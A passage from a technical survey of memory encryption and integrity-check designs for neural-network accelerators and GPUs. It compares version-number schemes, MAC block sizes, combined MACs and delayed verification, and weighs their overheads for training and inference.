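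*TNPU* (Lee, Kim and colleagues) keeps the version numbers on the CPU side. The design is for phones and other edge devices, where the CPU and the NPU are on one chip and share off-chip memory. An application in a CPU enclave (an isolated program, as in SGX) controls the NPU and keeps a table with a version number for each tensor. The table is in a 128 MB region that a conventional integrity tree protects. Each command to load or store a tile includes the number from the table, so the processor still consults the tree, but about once per tile rather than once per line.

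TNPU uses version numbers only in the MAC and encrypts data with AES-XTS, which depends on the address but not on a version number. Reusing a version number can therefore break freshness but cannot repeat a pad. However, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an attacker can see which blocks changed between two steps.

In simulations of inference on 14 models, TNPU reduced the average overhead from 21.1% to 9.0% on a small NPU and from 17.3% to 8.6% on a larger one. Lee and colleagues attribute the remaining overhead to MACs, which TNPU keeps for every 64 bytes. They did not test training. TNPU might work poorly for training that updates weights on the CPU, because CPU caches have no room for the version numbers, so the CPU has to bypass its caches whenever it reads or writes a tensor.

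*SoftVN* (Umar, Hua and colleagues, 2022) brings the idea to ordinary CPUs, where the caches are the main obstacle. A program may write a 64-byte line one value at a time, and the cache may send the line to memory several times before it is complete. SoftVN adds a 256-byte buffer that holds a line until the program moves on to the next one, so that all the changes count as one write. The program also fills in a 16-entry table in the processor core with the current version number for each range of addresses. When the processor reads from one of those ranges, it takes the version number from the table instead of waiting for memory.

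SoftVN still stores version numbers and a tree in memory, because a line may leave the cache long after the program has finished with the line's table entry. The processor updates these stored numbers in the background, where the delay matters less. In simulations of 12 programs, including short training runs of three image classifiers, the average overhead fell from 42% to 6%.

| Design | Number for writes | Number for reads | Trusted software on the host | Average overhead |
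|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | kernel on the accelerator | same kernel | code in the CPU's TEE | 4.7%, training |
| GuardNN | counters on the accelerator | untrusted host | none | about 7%, training |
| TNPU | table in protected CPU memory | same table | application and NPU driver | 8.6% to 9.0%, inference |
| SoftVN | program's number plus one | table in the CPU core | application | 6%, mixed CPU programs |

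The percentages come from different simulated chips, so they do not rank the designs, and one design's result can change a lot with the set-up. In the simulation in *Seculator* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2022), inference on an NPU was 22% slower than without protection for TNPU and 44% slower for GuardNN, while the GuardNN paper's own simulation found a slowdown of about 5%. But *Seculator* gave GuardNN a MAC for every 64 bytes and no cache for the MACs, whereas the GuardNN paper recommends larger blocks that match the accelerator's transfers. *Seculator* also describes GuardNN as relying on a trusted program on the host to generate the version numbers, which contradicts the GuardNN paper.

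Seculator, which covers only inference, generates version numbers with a small circuit, so it needs neither a table nor a program to track them. Shrivastava and Sarangi noticed that the numbers in a tiled layer follow a simple pattern. In the matrix multiplication above, the writes to C use n+1, n+1, n+2 and n+2. With more tiles, each number appears once per output tile before the next number starts. The circuit can produce the whole sequence from a short description of the layer.

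### Splitting tensors and reusing memory

A tensor's tiles can have different version numbers, as in step 3 of the matrix multiplication. TNPU handles this by expanding the tensor's table entry into one entry per tile, then merging the entries once all the tiles have the same number again. The table took up 1.3 KB on average and 7.5 KB at most. A 32 MiB weight matrix with 1,024 tiles would need about 8 KB of table space while the operation ran, assuming 8 bytes per entry.

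Merging also lets the next layer cut the tensor into different tiles, since all parts now have the same version number. Large MAC blocks are less flexible. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* lists overlapping tiles and changes of tiling between layers as unsolved problems for earlier designs that check integrity one layer at a time.

The software cannot merge tiles into one entry if they have been written different numbers of times. If a program updates only the top half of a matrix, the top might be at version 7 and the bottom at version 6. The software can keep two entries, or rewrite the bottom half at version 7 and waste memory traffic. A program that kept updating different slices would need more and more entries, in the worst case one per cache line again.

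SoftVN has the tightest limit, with 16 table entries and four slots in its write buffer. These only have to cover the tensors that a program is using at one moment. Umar and colleagues never needed more than six entries and two slots, even for larger models. Adam would need more slots because, for each layer, it reads a gradient and updates the weights, two averages and a 16-bit copy of the weights, which takes five entries and all four slots. Optimizer code that updates several layers at once, a common way to speed up training on GPUs, would not fit without changes.

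Training also reuses memory constantly, as gradients and new features replace features the program no longer needs. A new tensor's version number must be higher than any its addresses have had before. MGX ensures this by continuing from the highest feature version number so far instead of restarting at zero. With SoftVN, the program or its memory manager must record the highest number for each piece of freed memory.

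A crash erases the version numbers on the chip. If the accelerator then restarted from a checkpoint with its counters at zero and the same key, it would reuse old encryption pads. MGX and GuardNN avoid this by choosing new memory keys at the start of every session.

### Writes that depend on the data

Some networks use dynamic pruning, which skips calculations that seem unimportant for the current input. The compiler cannot know in advance which parts of a tensor the accelerator will write. Shrivastava and Sarangi exclude such networks and say that all earlier work does too.

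Hua and colleagues reply in the MGX paper that dynamic pruning only removes memory accesses. Suppose a layer has ten output tiles and pruning skips three. The accelerator writes the other seven with version number 101, and the next layer reads those seven with the same number and ignores the rest. No address is written twice under the same number, and leaving 101 unused for the three skipped tiles does no harm. To test this, they emulated MGX in software with several kinds of pruning and compressed storage, and found that the same numbering worked.

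The argument holds for features, because the accelerator computes them afresh for each input and never reads the skipped parts, but not for data that persists from step to step. Suppose an embedding table has 50,000 rows, one per token, and the optimizer writes only the rows for tokens in the current batch. After step 1,000, some rows are at version 1,000, some are at 999, and a rare token's row may still be at 12. To read a row, the accelerator needs the number of the step that last changed it, so every row needs its own version number.

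Adding up the gradients for such a table can cause a different problem, because the number of writes can depend on the training data. A token that appears five times in a batch contributes five times to the same row. If the accelerator writes each new sum to memory, it writes to the same address five times.

To avoid both problems, the accelerator could add up the gradients for repeated tokens on the chip and write each row once, and the optimizer could rewrite the whole table at every step. Standard Adam already does the latter, because its averages keep changing even for rows with no new gradient. The system could also protect irregular data in the traditional way, as Umar and colleagues do for a graph-search program that updates its nodes in random order. MGX's tests include a recommendation model with large embedding tables, but only for inference, where the tables never change, so they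 do not show which option is best for training.

Irregular reads are much less of a problem because they do not change version numbers. During inference, SoftVN gives all of a recommendation model's embedding tables one shared version number, even though the program looks up rows in an unpredictable order.

Unlike the accelerators that MGX simulates, GPUs have large hardware-managed caches. These may evict a line to memory before the program has finished writing it, then write it to memory again with the same version number. A GPU version of MGX would need something like SoftVN's write buffer, or caches that hold each line until the program has finished writing it.

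### When the software makes a mistake

In Intel's engine, the hardware increments the version number at every write, and no program can prevent this. MGX gives this job to software. Hua and colleagues argue that this adds little risk, because the software inside a TEE could already send the secrets out unencrypted, so the customer has to trust it anyway.

Accidental reuse of a version number could be hard to notice. If an MGX kernel reads with the wrong number, the MAC check fails and the run stops. But if it uses the same number for two writes to the same location and then reads the data back with that number, everything decrypts correctly. The model trains normally and every functional test passes, while anyone recording the memory bus collects pairs of ciphertexts encrypted with the same pad. A compiler that generates the numbers would make such mistakes less likely, but the customer would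 then depend on the compiler being correct.

The other designs limit the damage in different ways. GuardNN's write numbers come from hardware counters, so a faulty host program cannot cause a repeated pad. In TNPU, a repeated number weakens only freshness. SoftVN compares each new number with the one stored in memory and raises an exception unless the new one is higher, which catches the mistake before any data leaks. A wrong number on a read gets past SoftVN only if it is an old number and an attacker restores the matching old data at the same time. This protection requires keeping the stored version numbers and the integrity tree, which MGX was designed to remove.

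## How much data should one integrity check cover?

Once an accelerator computes its version numbers on the chip, MACs are the only security metadata left in memory. A MAC takes up about 8 bytes however much data it covers, so the simplest way to reduce the traffic is to compute each one over a larger block. Hua and colleagues chose 512 bytes for most of MGX's data, and point to CHaiDNN, a Xilinx accelerator that reads memory in chunks of that size. For the 32 MiB weight matrix used as an example earlier, the options look like this:

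| Data per MAC | Number of MACs | Total size | Extra traffic when streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 524,288 | 4 MiB | 12.5% |
| 256 bytes | 131,072 | 1 MiB | 3.1% |
| 512 bytes | 65,536 | 512 KiB | 1.6% |
| 4 KiB | 8,192 | 64 KiB | 0.2% |
| One tile (32 KiB) | 1,024 | 8 KiB | 0.02% |
| Whole matrix | 1 | 8 bytes | almost none |

Increasing the block size from 64 to 512 bytes removes seven eighths of the MAC traffic. Any further increase can save at most the remainder, which equals 1.6% of the data traffic. Larger blocks also cause problems, because the accelerator cannot finish a MAC until the whole block has arrived and cannot check only part of a block.

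### Waiting for the end of a block

In a conventional design, the accelerator doesn't compute on a block until its MAC matches. Han and colleagues simulated this rule on an NPU that performs about as well as an NVIDIA A100 GPU, with 32 MB of on-chip memory and 128 GB/s of memory bandwidth. They kept version numbers on the chip, as in MGX, and varied the amount of data each MAC covers from 64 bytes to 4 KiB. In their simulations, the overhead was about 12% at 64 bytes, fell at 256 bytes, then rose with every larger size and reached 13.0% at 4 KiB.

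With 4 KiB blocks, MACs add only 0.2% to the traffic, so nearly all of the 13% must come from waiting. At full speed, this chip receives 128 bytes per clock cycle, so a 64-byte block arrives within a single cycle, but a 4 KiB block takes 32. The chip decrypts the first lines of the block before the rest arrive, but its arithmetic units can't use them until the whole block has been verified. Han and colleagues criticise MGX and GuardNN for moving to 512-byte blocks without considering these stalls.

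The penalty depends on how much on-chip memory the accelerator reserves for waiting data. With enough of it, the accelerator can compute on one verified block while the next one arrives. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested large blocks with this kind of buffering in a design for running language models on edge devices. In the worst of ten test cases, the accelerator slowed by 4.4% with a MAC for every 512 bytes and by 3.1% with a MAC for each segment of 8 or 16 KiB. The overhead was therefore still falling at sizes well beyond the point where Han and colleagues saw it rise.

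The large segments needed a 32 KiB buffer for each stream of data. A matrix multiplication that reads two inputs and a set of partial sums would need about 100 KiB, a small fraction of the 32 MB on Han and colleagues' chip. Their 13% overhead probably comes from using 4 KiB blocks without enough buffering, rather than from the block size itself. However, the memory in Qi and colleagues' tests delivered only 4 bytes per cycle, and they calculated their figure for large segments by assuming that every MAC arrives before the accelerator needs it. A fast training chip with many blocks in flight would need more buffers.

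### Reading or writing part of a block

Suppose an accelerator changes one 64-byte cache line in a 4 KiB block. With a MAC for every 64 bytes, it writes the new line, loads the line that holds the MAC, updates the MAC and writes that line back. These three transfers move 192 bytes.

With one MAC for the whole block, the accelerator has to do much more:

1. It reads all 64 lines and the old MAC, and verifies the block.
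2. It encrypts the new data and puts it in place of the old line.
3. It computes a new MAC over all 64 lines.
4. It writes the changed line and the new MAC to memory.

This moves 4,288 bytes, 22 times as much. The accelerator cannot skip the first step, because it would then sign whatever an attacker had put in the other 63 lines. If the block also has a single version number, the new number changes the encryption pad for every line, so the accelerator must re-encrypt the whole block and write it back. This nearly doubles the data moved, to 8,320 bytes.

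Small reads have a similar problem, called read amplification. If one MAC covers 4,096 bytes, the accelerator has to fetch all of them, plus a 64-byte line of MACs, to check a 64-byte read. That is 4,160 bytes, compared with 128 if each MAC covered 64 bytes.

Large matrix multiplications rarely access memory this way, but recommendation models do. They look up users and products in embedding tables, where a row of sixteen 32-bit numbers takes up 64 bytes. With 512-byte blocks, the accelerator would move 576 bytes per row, compared with 128 bytes for 64-byte blocks. Hua and colleagues therefore kept one MAC per 64 bytes for the embedding tables of DLRM, the recommendation model in their tests. They did the same for their genome accelerator, which reads from effectively random locations. Its MACs added 12.5% to the traffic but only 4% to the run time.

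Language models also have embedding tables, but with much longer rows. A row of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 8 KiB, or sixteen complete 512-byte blocks, so a lookup fetches no unneeded data. Larger blocks could still waste bandwidth elsewhere. In Qi and colleagues' design, every read of the weights has to start at the beginning of an 8 KiB segment, and fetching a random 512-byte piece transferred 8.7 times that many bytes.

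Irregular data does not always need small blocks. In graph processing, Hua and colleagues divide the table of connections into pieces of unequal size. The accelerator reads the same pieces on every pass, so one MAC can cover each piece, whatever its size.

### When blocks and tiles do not line up

An accelerator that only handles large tiles may still read partial blocks, because one layer of a network often divides data differently from the next. In image networks, which slide a small filter across the image, neighbouring tiles also overlap at the edges, so the accelerator reads the shared strip twice.

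*Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* gives the example of a layer that writes an 8-by-8 grid of numbers, from which the next layer reads a 5-by-5 tile. If each MAC covers one of the first layer's tiles, the new tile overlaps four of them. If those tiles are 4 by 4, the accelerator must fetch all 64 numbers to use 25. With blocks of two numbers each, it fetches only 30 numbers but needs 15 MACs.

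The paper's solution is to put a block boundary wherever either layer has a tile boundary, so that every tile consists of complete blocks. In a second example, the accelerator reads 48 pieces of data and two MACs when the blocks follow the first layer's tiles, 24 pieces and three MACs when the blocks are thin slices, and 20 pieces and two MACs with the combined boundaries. A compiler can work out these boundaries in advance only if it knows the tile sizes. Text sequences of varying length would require new boundaries while the model is running.

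*Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* uses the greatest common divisor to set the block width instead. Suppose one layer writes strips 12 numbers wide, the next reads strips 8 wide, and the two overlap by 4. That leaves 8 numbers of the first strip and 4 of the second outside the overlap. The greatest common divisor of 8, 4 and 4 is 4, so blocks 4 wide fit both layers. With strips of 9 and 8 and an overlap of 1, the divisor is 1, and every number needs its own MAC. Storing them all would be impractical, but the design combines them into one MAC per layer.

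The same paper extends the SeDA simulations described earlier. On the server chip, it found:

| Scheme | Extra traffic | Extra run time |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's scheme, 64 bytes | 30% | 22.0% |
| Intel's scheme, 512 bytes | about 22% | 8.5% |
| MGX, 64 bytes | 12.5% | 10.9% |
| MGX, 512 bytes | about 9% | 4.3% |
| One MAC per layer | 0.12% | negligible |

If blocks and tiles lined up perfectly, 512-byte MACs would add only 1.6% to MGX's traffic. The paper attributes the modest gain to misalignment. Hua and colleagues found 2.4% extra traffic for inference with 512-byte blocks on a similar chip, so the extra traffic from misalignment seems to depend heavily on the networks and on how the simulator divides them into tiles. Shrivastava and Sarangi call 512-byte blocks impractical for modern image networks because the blocks restrict the order in which the next layer can read its data.

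Misalignment should affect language models less, because they consist mainly of matrix multiplications, which have no sliding filter. *Efficient Scheduling Exploration* expects its block boundaries to bring little benefit in such layers. In training, however, the backward pass multiplies by the transpose of each weight matrix and may divide it into different tiles from the forward pass, a mismatch that does not arise in inference. None of these misalignment simulations includes a backward pass.

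### One MAC for a whole tensor

TensorTEE, Han and colleagues' design, avoids choosing a block size by using one MAC per tensor. The accelerator still computes a MAC for each 64-byte line, but combines them all by XOR:

MAC(tensor) = MAC(line 1) XOR MAC(line 2) XOR … XOR MAC(line n)

For the 32 MiB matrix, the accelerator computes 524,288 line MACs as the data arrives, but keeps only their running 56-bit XOR. XOR gives the same result in any order, so the accelerator can write the tensor in one set of tiles and read it back in another. It only has to include each line's MAC exactly once, because a MAC included twice cancels itself out.

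The accelerator cannot wait for the whole tensor before it starts computing, because this one matrix would fill all 32 MB of on-chip memory. TensorTEE therefore uses delayed verification, in which the accelerator computes on the decrypted data immediately and compares the total with the expected MAC after the last line arrives. In the simulation, the overhead was 2.5%, compared with 13.0% for conventional checks on 4 KiB blocks.

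With delayed verification, tampered data can affect results before the accelerator detects the tampering. Suppose an attacker changes weight matrix A, and the accelerator multiplies a batch by it to get B. B is wrong, but its MAC is valid because the accelerator computed that MAC itself, so checking B later would not detect the error.

To keep track of such results, TensorTEE gives every tensor a poison bit, which is 1 while the tensor might be corrupt. Tensor A is poisoned until its check finishes, and so is anything the accelerator computes from A in the meantime. A barrier instruction keeps data from leaving the accelerator until the poison bits of all the tensors involved are 0. The compiler inserts this barrier at certain functions, such as the one that copies gradients to the CPU. A counter also limits the number of unverified tensors, so that the accelerator does not continue for long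 after a check has failed.

The barrier adds only a few cycles, because the accelerator computes the MACs alongside its other work and only the final comparison remains. However, Han and colleagues simulated only one NPU. With several accelerators, an all-reduce also sends gradients off the chip, so each all-reduce would need a barrier. Without it, one accelerator could pass corrupt gradients to all the others before detecting the corruption.

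### Swapped blocks and changes that cancel out

XOR is convenient for combining MACs because their order doesn't affect the result, but this also creates a risk. Suppose each MAC depended only on the key and the contents of its block, and two blocks had the MACs 1011 and 0110. Their XOR is 1101. If an attacker swapped the blocks, the accelerator would combine the same two MACs in the opposite order and get 1101 again, so the check would miss the swap. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators* calls this a re-permutation attack.

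Including the address in each MAC prevents the attack. The two swapped blocks then get new MACs, perhaps 0011 and 1000, and the total changes to 1011. The paper's MAC also covers the layer number and the block's position within the layer. The paper describes the swapped tiles as still decrypting correctly, but in its own formula the encryption pad depends on the address, so they would decrypt to noise. Without the address in the MAC, the check would still pass and the network would compute on that noise.

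If the combined MAC is stored in untrusted memory, as in the paper's simulations, each MAC must include the version number. Otherwise an attacker could replay an old tensor along with its combined MAC. TensorTEE keeps its combined MACs on the chip, where an attacker cannot restore an old one.

Han and colleagues point out that a combined MAC is no easier to guess than a single one, since the XOR of 56-bit MACs is still 56 bits long. *Efficient Scheduling Exploration* also argues that forging a combined MAC is as hard as breaking the underlying MAC, even if the attacker changes many blocks at once.

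That argument holds only if each MAC looks random to the attacker, which is not true of every fast hash. The engine simulated in the paper uses GHASH, a linear hash. Flipping one bit of a block changes the GHASH result by an amount that depends on the key and the bit's position, but not on the rest of the data. If an attacker flips the same bit in two blocks of the same size, both MACs change by the same amount and the changes cancel out in the XOR, so the attacker doesn't need to know the key. GHASH would catch both changes if each block were checked separately. A design that combines MACs by XOR needs a hash without this weakness, such as SHA-256, which Shrivastava and Sarangi use.

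### Checking a layer at a time

Seculator, the inference accelerator by Shrivastava and Sarangi, combines the MACs of a whole layer and also covers partial results. It has three 256-bit registers for this. One adds up the MACs of everything the layer writes, and another adds up those of the partial results that the layer reads back. The third adds up the MACs of the finished output when the next layer reads it for the first time. If nobody has tampered with the data, then:

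writes = partial results read back XOR first reads by the next layer

For the matrix multiplication from the previous section, the MACs enter the equation as follows:

| Data | Enters the left side | Enters the right side |
|---|---|---|
| C1 at n+1 | write in step 1 | read in step 3 |
| C2 at n+1 | write in step 2 | read in step 4 |
| C1 at n+2 | write in step 3 | first read by the next layer |
| C2 at n+2 | write in step 4 | first read by the next layer |

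Both sides contain the same four MACs. If an attacker changed C1 before step 3, one MAC on the right would differ and the totals would not match. The next layer can read the tiles in any order, but it must read all of them at least once, since the MAC of an unread tile would appear only on the left.

An accelerator may also read the same input tile many times. Shrivastava and Sarangi use another register to add up the MACs from every read of the inputs. The total should be zero after an even number of reads and equal the MAC from the first read after an odd number. This test appears to miss some attacks. Suppose the accelerator reads a tile four times, and an attacker supplies the same altered version for the second and third reads. The two wrong MACs cancel each other, as do the two correct ones, and the first read was genuine, so every check passes. Comparing the totals after each complete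 pass over the inputs would catch this attack.

In simulations with five image classifiers, Seculator, which combines MACs by layer, ran inference 16% faster than TNPU, which stores a MAC for every 64 bytes. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators* also combines MACs by layer, which reduced the extra traffic to 0.12%. It can use a single MAC for all of a model's weights, but the result of that check isn't available until inference has finished. In *Efficient Scheduling Exploration*, combining MACs accounted for most of a 91.2% reduction in metadata traffic, with a smaller contribution from better block boundaries.

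Seculator would need changes to support training. The forward pass saves each layer's output for the backward pass, which may read it long after the next layer has used it. Seculator reuses its registers from layer to layer, so by then it would have lost the total for that layer. Saving one 32-byte total per layer would solve this and take only about 4 KB for a 127-layer network. TensorTEE already keeps a MAC for each tensor, and it is the only one of these combined-MAC designs whose designers tested it on training.

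### What unverified data can affect

Han and colleagues argue that delayed verification is safe on an accelerator because tampered data cannot leave it. An NPU has no operating system and cannot write files, and the barrier stops corrupt results from reaching the CPU. An attacker could still waste some computing time, but TEEs do not prevent denial of service anyway.

This argument does not extend to the accelerator's code. An attacker who could change even a few instructions might make the chip read from an address that depends on a secret weight. Addresses are not encrypted, so the attacker could read the secret from the memory bus before the MAC check failed. Changing a pointer can have the same effect if the program then treats secret data as the next address. TensorTEE therefore flags every request for instructions, and the memory controller delivers the code only after checking it.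 The delay should matter little, because a short program can process gigabytes of data.

Some ordinary data also determines addresses. A token number selects a row of an embedding table. A mixture-of-experts model uses intermediate results to choose which few of its many sub-networks process each token, and therefore which weights to read. If the accelerator uses these values before checking them, an attacker can watch how its memory accesses change. Han and colleagues' argument does not cover this case. Qi and colleagues mention the risk of such leaks when a processor uses unverified data. SILK does not let data determine an address until the data has passed a preliminary check.

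The effect on speed depends on the kind of data. For continuous streams of weights, Qi and colleagues found that computing first and checking later was faster than SILK by at most half a percentage point. Language models also use small tables to find earlier parts of a conversation in memory. Each table contains the address of the next read, so the accelerator has to wait for the check. These lookups added 6.07 percentage points to the run time when the check covered an 8 KiB segment, but only 0.41 points with SILK, which could confirm the 512-byte table without waiting for the rest of the segment. An accelerator with one MAC per tensor would still need small blocks for this kind of data.

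## What can hardware do when it does not know the access pattern?

MGX and similar designs depend on a compiler that plans every write in advance, but ordinary GPU programs have no such plan. A GPU programmer can write any kernel, usually one for each operation, and the GPU's caches determine when each line returns to memory. Chips on which a CPU, a GPU and NPUs share one memory are harder still, because their access patterns mix. The hardware has to infer from memory traffic which regions can share metadata.

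Most of the GPU research assumes GDDR memory. *PSSM* (Yuan, Solihin and Zhou, 2021) argues that attackers can easily reach GDDR chips, since technicians routinely replace faulty ones. It adds that rowhammer, an attack that flips bits by repeatedly accessing nearby memory rows, can alter even memory stacked inside the processor's package. Large training GPUs mostly use stacked memory, so the protection designs from this research matter for training mainly to customers who do not trust stacked memory.

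### Scanning for shared version numbers

Na, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Common Counters*, noticed that GPU programs tend to write memory evenly. The host copies in data that never changes again, or a kernel sweeps through an array and writes every element the same number of times. Their GPU keeps a version number for each 128-byte cache line and an integrity tree above them, but usually avoids reading either:

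1. When a program starts, the GPU chooses a new encryption key and resets the program's version numbers to zero.
2. After each copy from the host and each kernel, it scans the version numbers of the regions that changed.
3. If all the numbers in a 128 KB segment are equal, it records a 4-bit code for the segment. The code points to one of 15 shared version numbers on the chip, and the remaining code marks segments with no shared number.
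4. When it later reads from a segment with a shared number, it can make the encryption pad without fetching the line's own number.
5. When it writes to a segment, it updates the line's own number as usual and stops using the shared one until the next scan.

The shared version number always equals the real one, so the method does not weaken security. It saves bandwidth because one 128-byte line of codes covers 32 MB of data, while a line of ordinary version numbers covers 16 KB.

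In a set of GPU benchmarks, 61.6% of 32 KB chunks had uniform write counts, but only 27.5% of 2 MB chunks did. Seven larger applications, including one training iteration of a text generator, gave similar figures and never needed more than five distinct write counts. These figures are approximate because Na and colleagues counted writes by the GPU's cores, not writes from its cache to memory.

Scanning took at most 0.372% of the run time in the six listed programs. It should take little time in training too. In the earlier example with 2 billion parameters, the optimizer rewrites 28 GB, which needs about 219 MB of version numbers in this layout. Reading them takes 0.11 ms at 2 TB/s, while the update takes 28 ms. The limit of 15 shared numbers might be more of a problem, because training reuses memory for tensors with different write counts.

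The best-known result for Common Counters is a throughput loss of only 2.9%. That figure assumes that MACs add no memory traffic because they are carried in the extra memory chips that some servers use for error correction. With MACs in ordinary memory, the loss was 13.9%, which is more realistic for the GDDR memory that Na and colleagues simulated. *Adaptive Security Support for Heterogeneous Memory on GPUs* (Yuan, Awad and colleagues, 2022) points out that GDDR stores error-correction bits alongside the data, not in separate chips. On that paper's own set of 15 memory-intensive programs, Common Counters lost 49.4% of throughput.

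### Why GPUs fetch the same metadata repeatedly

Much of that 49.4% comes from how GPUs divide their memory. A GPU might have 12 or 32 memory partitions, each with its own controller, and it spreads neighbouring addresses across them. One line of version numbers therefore covers data in many partitions, and each controller fetches its own copy. PSSM avoids this duplication by organising metadata by each data line's position within its partition. It also arranges metadata in 32-byte sectors, the smallest unit that these GPUs fetch.

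In the thesis *Bandwidth-Efficient Secure Memory Designs for GPUs*, Yuan (2023) reports that PSSM reduced average throughput loss from 59.22% to 16.84%. With encryption but no integrity checks, the loss fell from 29.53% to 5.18%. PSSM can save more bandwidth by using 4-byte MACs, but a blind forgery then succeeds once in 2^32 attempts on average, compared with once in 2^56 for Intel's engine.

A GPU runs thousands of threads and can switch to another while one waits for data, so extra delay slows it only a little. Yuan therefore suggests encrypting the data directly with AES, so that decryption needs no version numbers. Freshness would still require version numbers or a tree over the data.

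*CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting model weights in GPU memory, states that the high-bandwidth memory of NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs is unencrypted because encryption would add a prohibitive overhead to every access. Yuan's simulations cast doubt on that explanation, since encryption alone added fairly little overhead and integrity protection caused most of the performance loss. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) also contradicts *CloakLM* about the hardware, listing memory encryption as a feature of the B100, a Blackwell GPU.

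### Detecting read-only and streamed data

Yuan and colleagues extended PSSM with two detectors, one for data that the GPU only reads and one for data that it streams.

Read-only data needs a MAC but no version number of its own, since there is no older version to replay. The GPU marks each 16 KB region as read-only when the host fills it, and uses one on-chip version number for all such regions. At the first write to a region, the GPU copies the shared number into the region's ordinary version numbers, increments the one for the changed line, and starts using the integrity tree for that region. If the host refills a region between kernels, the shared number must increase, or an attacker could replay the previous kernel's input.

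The streaming detector tracks eight 4 KB chunks at a time in each partition. It has one bit for each of a chunk's 32 cache lines and sets the bit when the GPU accesses that line. After 32 accesses or 6,000 cycles, it checks the bits. If all are set, the GPU uses one MAC for the whole chunk. Otherwise, it uses one MAC per line.

The read-only detector was right for 89.31% of accesses and the streaming detector for 83.36%. Errors waste bandwidth but do not weaken protection. The worst case occurs when the GPU has wrongly treated a chunk as streamed and the chunk may have changed since the host filled it. The GPU must then fetch the whole chunk to compute fresh MACs for its lines.

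On the 15 programs, conventional protection increased memory traffic by 189% and reduced throughput by 53.9%, so a program took about twice as long. With the two detectors, traffic increased by 5.95% and throughput fell by 8.09%. The thesis reports a loss of 10.2% for the same design on 14 programs. Losses stayed relatively high for programs with random accesses and many writes. The simulated GPU also sends data to its cores before the integrity check finishes, so these results benefit from delayed verification.

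The read-only detector would probably help training less than inference. Weights count as read-only when the host first loads them, but they lose that status at the optimizer's first update. The GPU restores it only through a software request, which changes the shared number, so any other read-only data must be re-encrypted. But read-only detection accounted for only about 2.5 percentage points of the improvement over PSSM. Larger MAC blocks accounted for about 8, and they should still work for weights and gradients.

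Yuan's thesis also describes a later design that stores version numbers more compactly. Each 16 KB chunk has a 7-bit base number and two 2-bit differences, one for the most common distance from the base and one for the largest. The GPU computes possible version numbers from these and uses the MAC to identify the right one. Lines in a chunk can therefore have different numbers, which Common Counters does not allow. Throughput fell by only 2.01%, but the design relies on compressing the data to fit the MACs in the same cache lines, and dense 16-bit weights may not compress well enough because their low-order bits look nearly random.

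### Checking the data against familiar values

*Plutus* (Abdullah, Zhou and Awad, 2023) verifies some data without reading its MAC. This works because GPU programs often read the same values many times, and tampered data is very unlikely to decrypt to several of them.

This does not work with counter mode, where flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips one bit of the plaintext. Plutus instead uses AES-XTS, with the address and version number as additional inputs. Changing any bit of a 16-byte ciphertext block then makes the whole block decrypt to random-looking data. The tree still protects the version numbers, so a replayed block also decrypts to random-looking data.

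Each memory partition keeps a cache of 256 recent 32-bit values. After decrypting a 16-byte block, the GPU splits it into four values and compares the upper 28 bits of each with the cache. A random value matches with a probability of at most 256/2^28, or 2^−20. The block passes if at least three of its four values match, which happens by chance with a probability of about:

4 × (2^−20)^3 = 2^−58

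This is lower than the 2^−56 chance of guessing one of Intel's MACs. The GPU reads 32 bytes at a time, and both halves must pass because an attacker might change only one. If either fails, the GPU checks the MAC instead. It can also skip updating the MAC after a write, but only if the data matches values that will stay in the cache permanently, since other values might be gone by the time it reads the data again.

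Plutus also shrinks metadata blocks from 128 to 32 bytes, so the GPU doesn't have to fetch 128 bytes to verify one version number. In addition, it keeps a 3-bit copy of each version number, with its own small tree, and uses the full number only after the copy overflows.

| Part of Plutus | Average throughput gain over PSSM |
|---|---|
| Checking values | 4.94% |
| Smaller metadata blocks | 10.57% |
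| 3-bit version numbers | 2.07% |
| All together | 16.86% |

The paper's conclusion gives the total as 11.65%, without explaining the difference. Either way, smaller metadata blocks help more than the value check. Plutus reduces how much metadata the GPU fetches at once but still has a MAC for every 32 bytes of data, so this result does not contradict the case for larger protected blocks.

Abdullah and colleagues did not test neural network training. Many intermediate results are zero and would pass the value check, but dense weights would probably fail it, since each 32-bit value holds two different 16-bit weights. The 3-bit version numbers would overflow after seven optimizer steps. The value check also leaks information, because an observer who sees whether a MAC is read can tell whether the block contains common values. Abdullah and colleagues acknowledge the leak and suggest hiding it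 with random extra reads, which would use up some of the bandwidth saved.

### Four block sizes in one tree

The GPU designs above compute MACs over larger blocks or bypass the tree in some cases. Lee and colleagues, whose 2025 simulations of an edge chip supplied some of the 64-byte baseline figures, instead changed the tree. Their design protects memory in blocks of 64 bytes, 512 bytes, 4 KB or 32 KB, and chooses the size while programs run.

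They first measured how much neighbouring data each processor uses within about 16,000 cycles. For the NPU, 64.5% of requests belonged to complete 32 KB streams, with a higher share of 74.1% for the image classifier AlexNet. The CPU mostly accessed single 64-byte lines. Among GPU programs, matrix multiplication used large blocks, while the PageRank graph algorithm used small ones. In their conference slides, Lee and colleagues describe the GPU's typical blocks as medium-sized, at 512 bytes or 4 KB.

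Fixing one block size per processor does not solve the problem, because even a program that mostly streams data makes enough small accesses that using large blocks everywhere slows it down. When Lee and colleagues gave each processor its best block size above 64 bytes, AlexNet ran 13.6% slower than with 64-byte blocks. Choosing the best size for each 512 bytes of memory made it 15.6% faster.

#### Choosing a size

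An access tracker records which cache lines the processors use. It has 12 entries, each with one bit for each of the 512 lines in a 32 KB chunk. An entry closes after 512 accesses or about 16,000 cycles, or when the tracker needs the space for another chunk.

The hardware then divides the 512 bits into 64 groups of eight. If all eight bits in a group are set, it marks the corresponding 512 bytes as streamed. If all 64 groups are marked, the whole chunk can be one 32 KB block. A table in protected memory uses 16 bytes per chunk to store its current and next block sizes, or 2 MB for 4 GB of data.

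#### Moving a version number up the tree

The tree is eight-way, as in Intel's engine, and the design uses the counters already in its upper levels as version numbers for larger blocks:

| Block size | Where the version number is | Version numbers per 32 KB | MACs per 32 KB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | bottom level | 512 | 512 |
| 512 bytes | one level up | 64 | 64 |
| 4 KB | two levels up | 8 | 8 |
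| 32 KB | three levels up | 1 | 1 |

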